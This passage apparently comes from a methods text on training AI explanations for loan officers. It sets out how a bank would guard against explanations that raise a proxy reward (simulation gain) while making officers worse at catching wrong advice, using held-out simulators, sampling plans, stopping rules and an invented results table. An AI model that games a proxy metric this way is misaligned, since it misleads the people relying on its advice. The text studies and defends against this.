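Suppose the bank wants explanations that help officers lend to people who will repay. Its task model is right on 75% of applications, and the bank has 10,000 past loans with known outcomes. It could use 6,000 for training, 2,500 for checks during training and 1,500 for one final test.

The bank could train on simulation gain, which is easy to measure, and keep officers' decisions for the checks. The task model should stay fixed during training so it cannot become easier to predict, and simulators should predict its output on applications other than the one explained. The reward should come from several simulators, and the explanations should have to beat a baseline that only leaks the answer. The bank can run frequent checks with a simulator from a different model family, which it never uses in training.

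Officers' decisions are more expensive, so the bank might collect them before training and at three points during it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, the bank needs about 390 decisions on wrong recommendations for each version. A random sample would need about 1,560 applications to include that many. If the bank selects the sample so that half the recommendations are wrong, 780 applications are enough, but it must then reweight the results to match the model's real accuracy. It should also avoid telling officers the right answers during the test, or they may notice the unusual number of errors and become more suspicious. Several decisions by the same officer are less informative than the same number by different officers, so the bank will need somewhat more decisions than these figures suggest.

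For each version, the bank should report how often officers accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. It should also report these figures for groups that the model may treat differently, such as self-employed people, recent job-changers and residents of particular districts. If self-employed people are 5% of applicants, a sample of 390 errors may include only about 20 from their applications, so the bank would have to deliberately add more.

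Before training begins, the bank should commit to stopping and returning to the previous version if any of the following happens:

- officers reject at least 10 percentage points less wrong advice than at the best earlier check, overall or in a group with enough cases
- the share of correct decisions clearly falls
- simulation gain keeps rising with the training simulators but falls with the held-out one.

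The table gives invented results. The last column uses the earlier formula for correct decisions, with 75% of the advice being right.

| Check | Gain, training simulators | Gain, held-out simulator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 points | 8 points | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |
| First | 14 points | 12 points | 92% | 48% | 81.0% |
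| Second | 19 points | 14 points | 94% | 50% | 83.0% |
| Third | 24 points | 14 points | 97% | 36% | 81.8% |

At the third check, the average share of correct decisions has fallen by only about 1 point and is still well above its starting level. But the share of wrong advice that officers reject has fallen by 14 points, so the bank stops the training under the first rule and returns to the second version. If it had looked only at the average, it might have continued.

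If simulation gain had risen at every check while decisions stayed the same, it would have been the wrong target. The bank could train on officers' decisions instead, but it would need a new held-out measure, such as repayment on future loans.

The bank should run the final test once on the chosen version, comparing officers who see its explanations with officers who see only the model's advice. If the version fails and the bank adjusts the training, the next version needs a new final test.

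The bank never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and no way of splitting its past loan data can supply that information. It could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, accepting some losses in return for the information. After launch, it could also withhold explanations from some officers for comparison, and ask rejected applicants what they changed and whether it helped.
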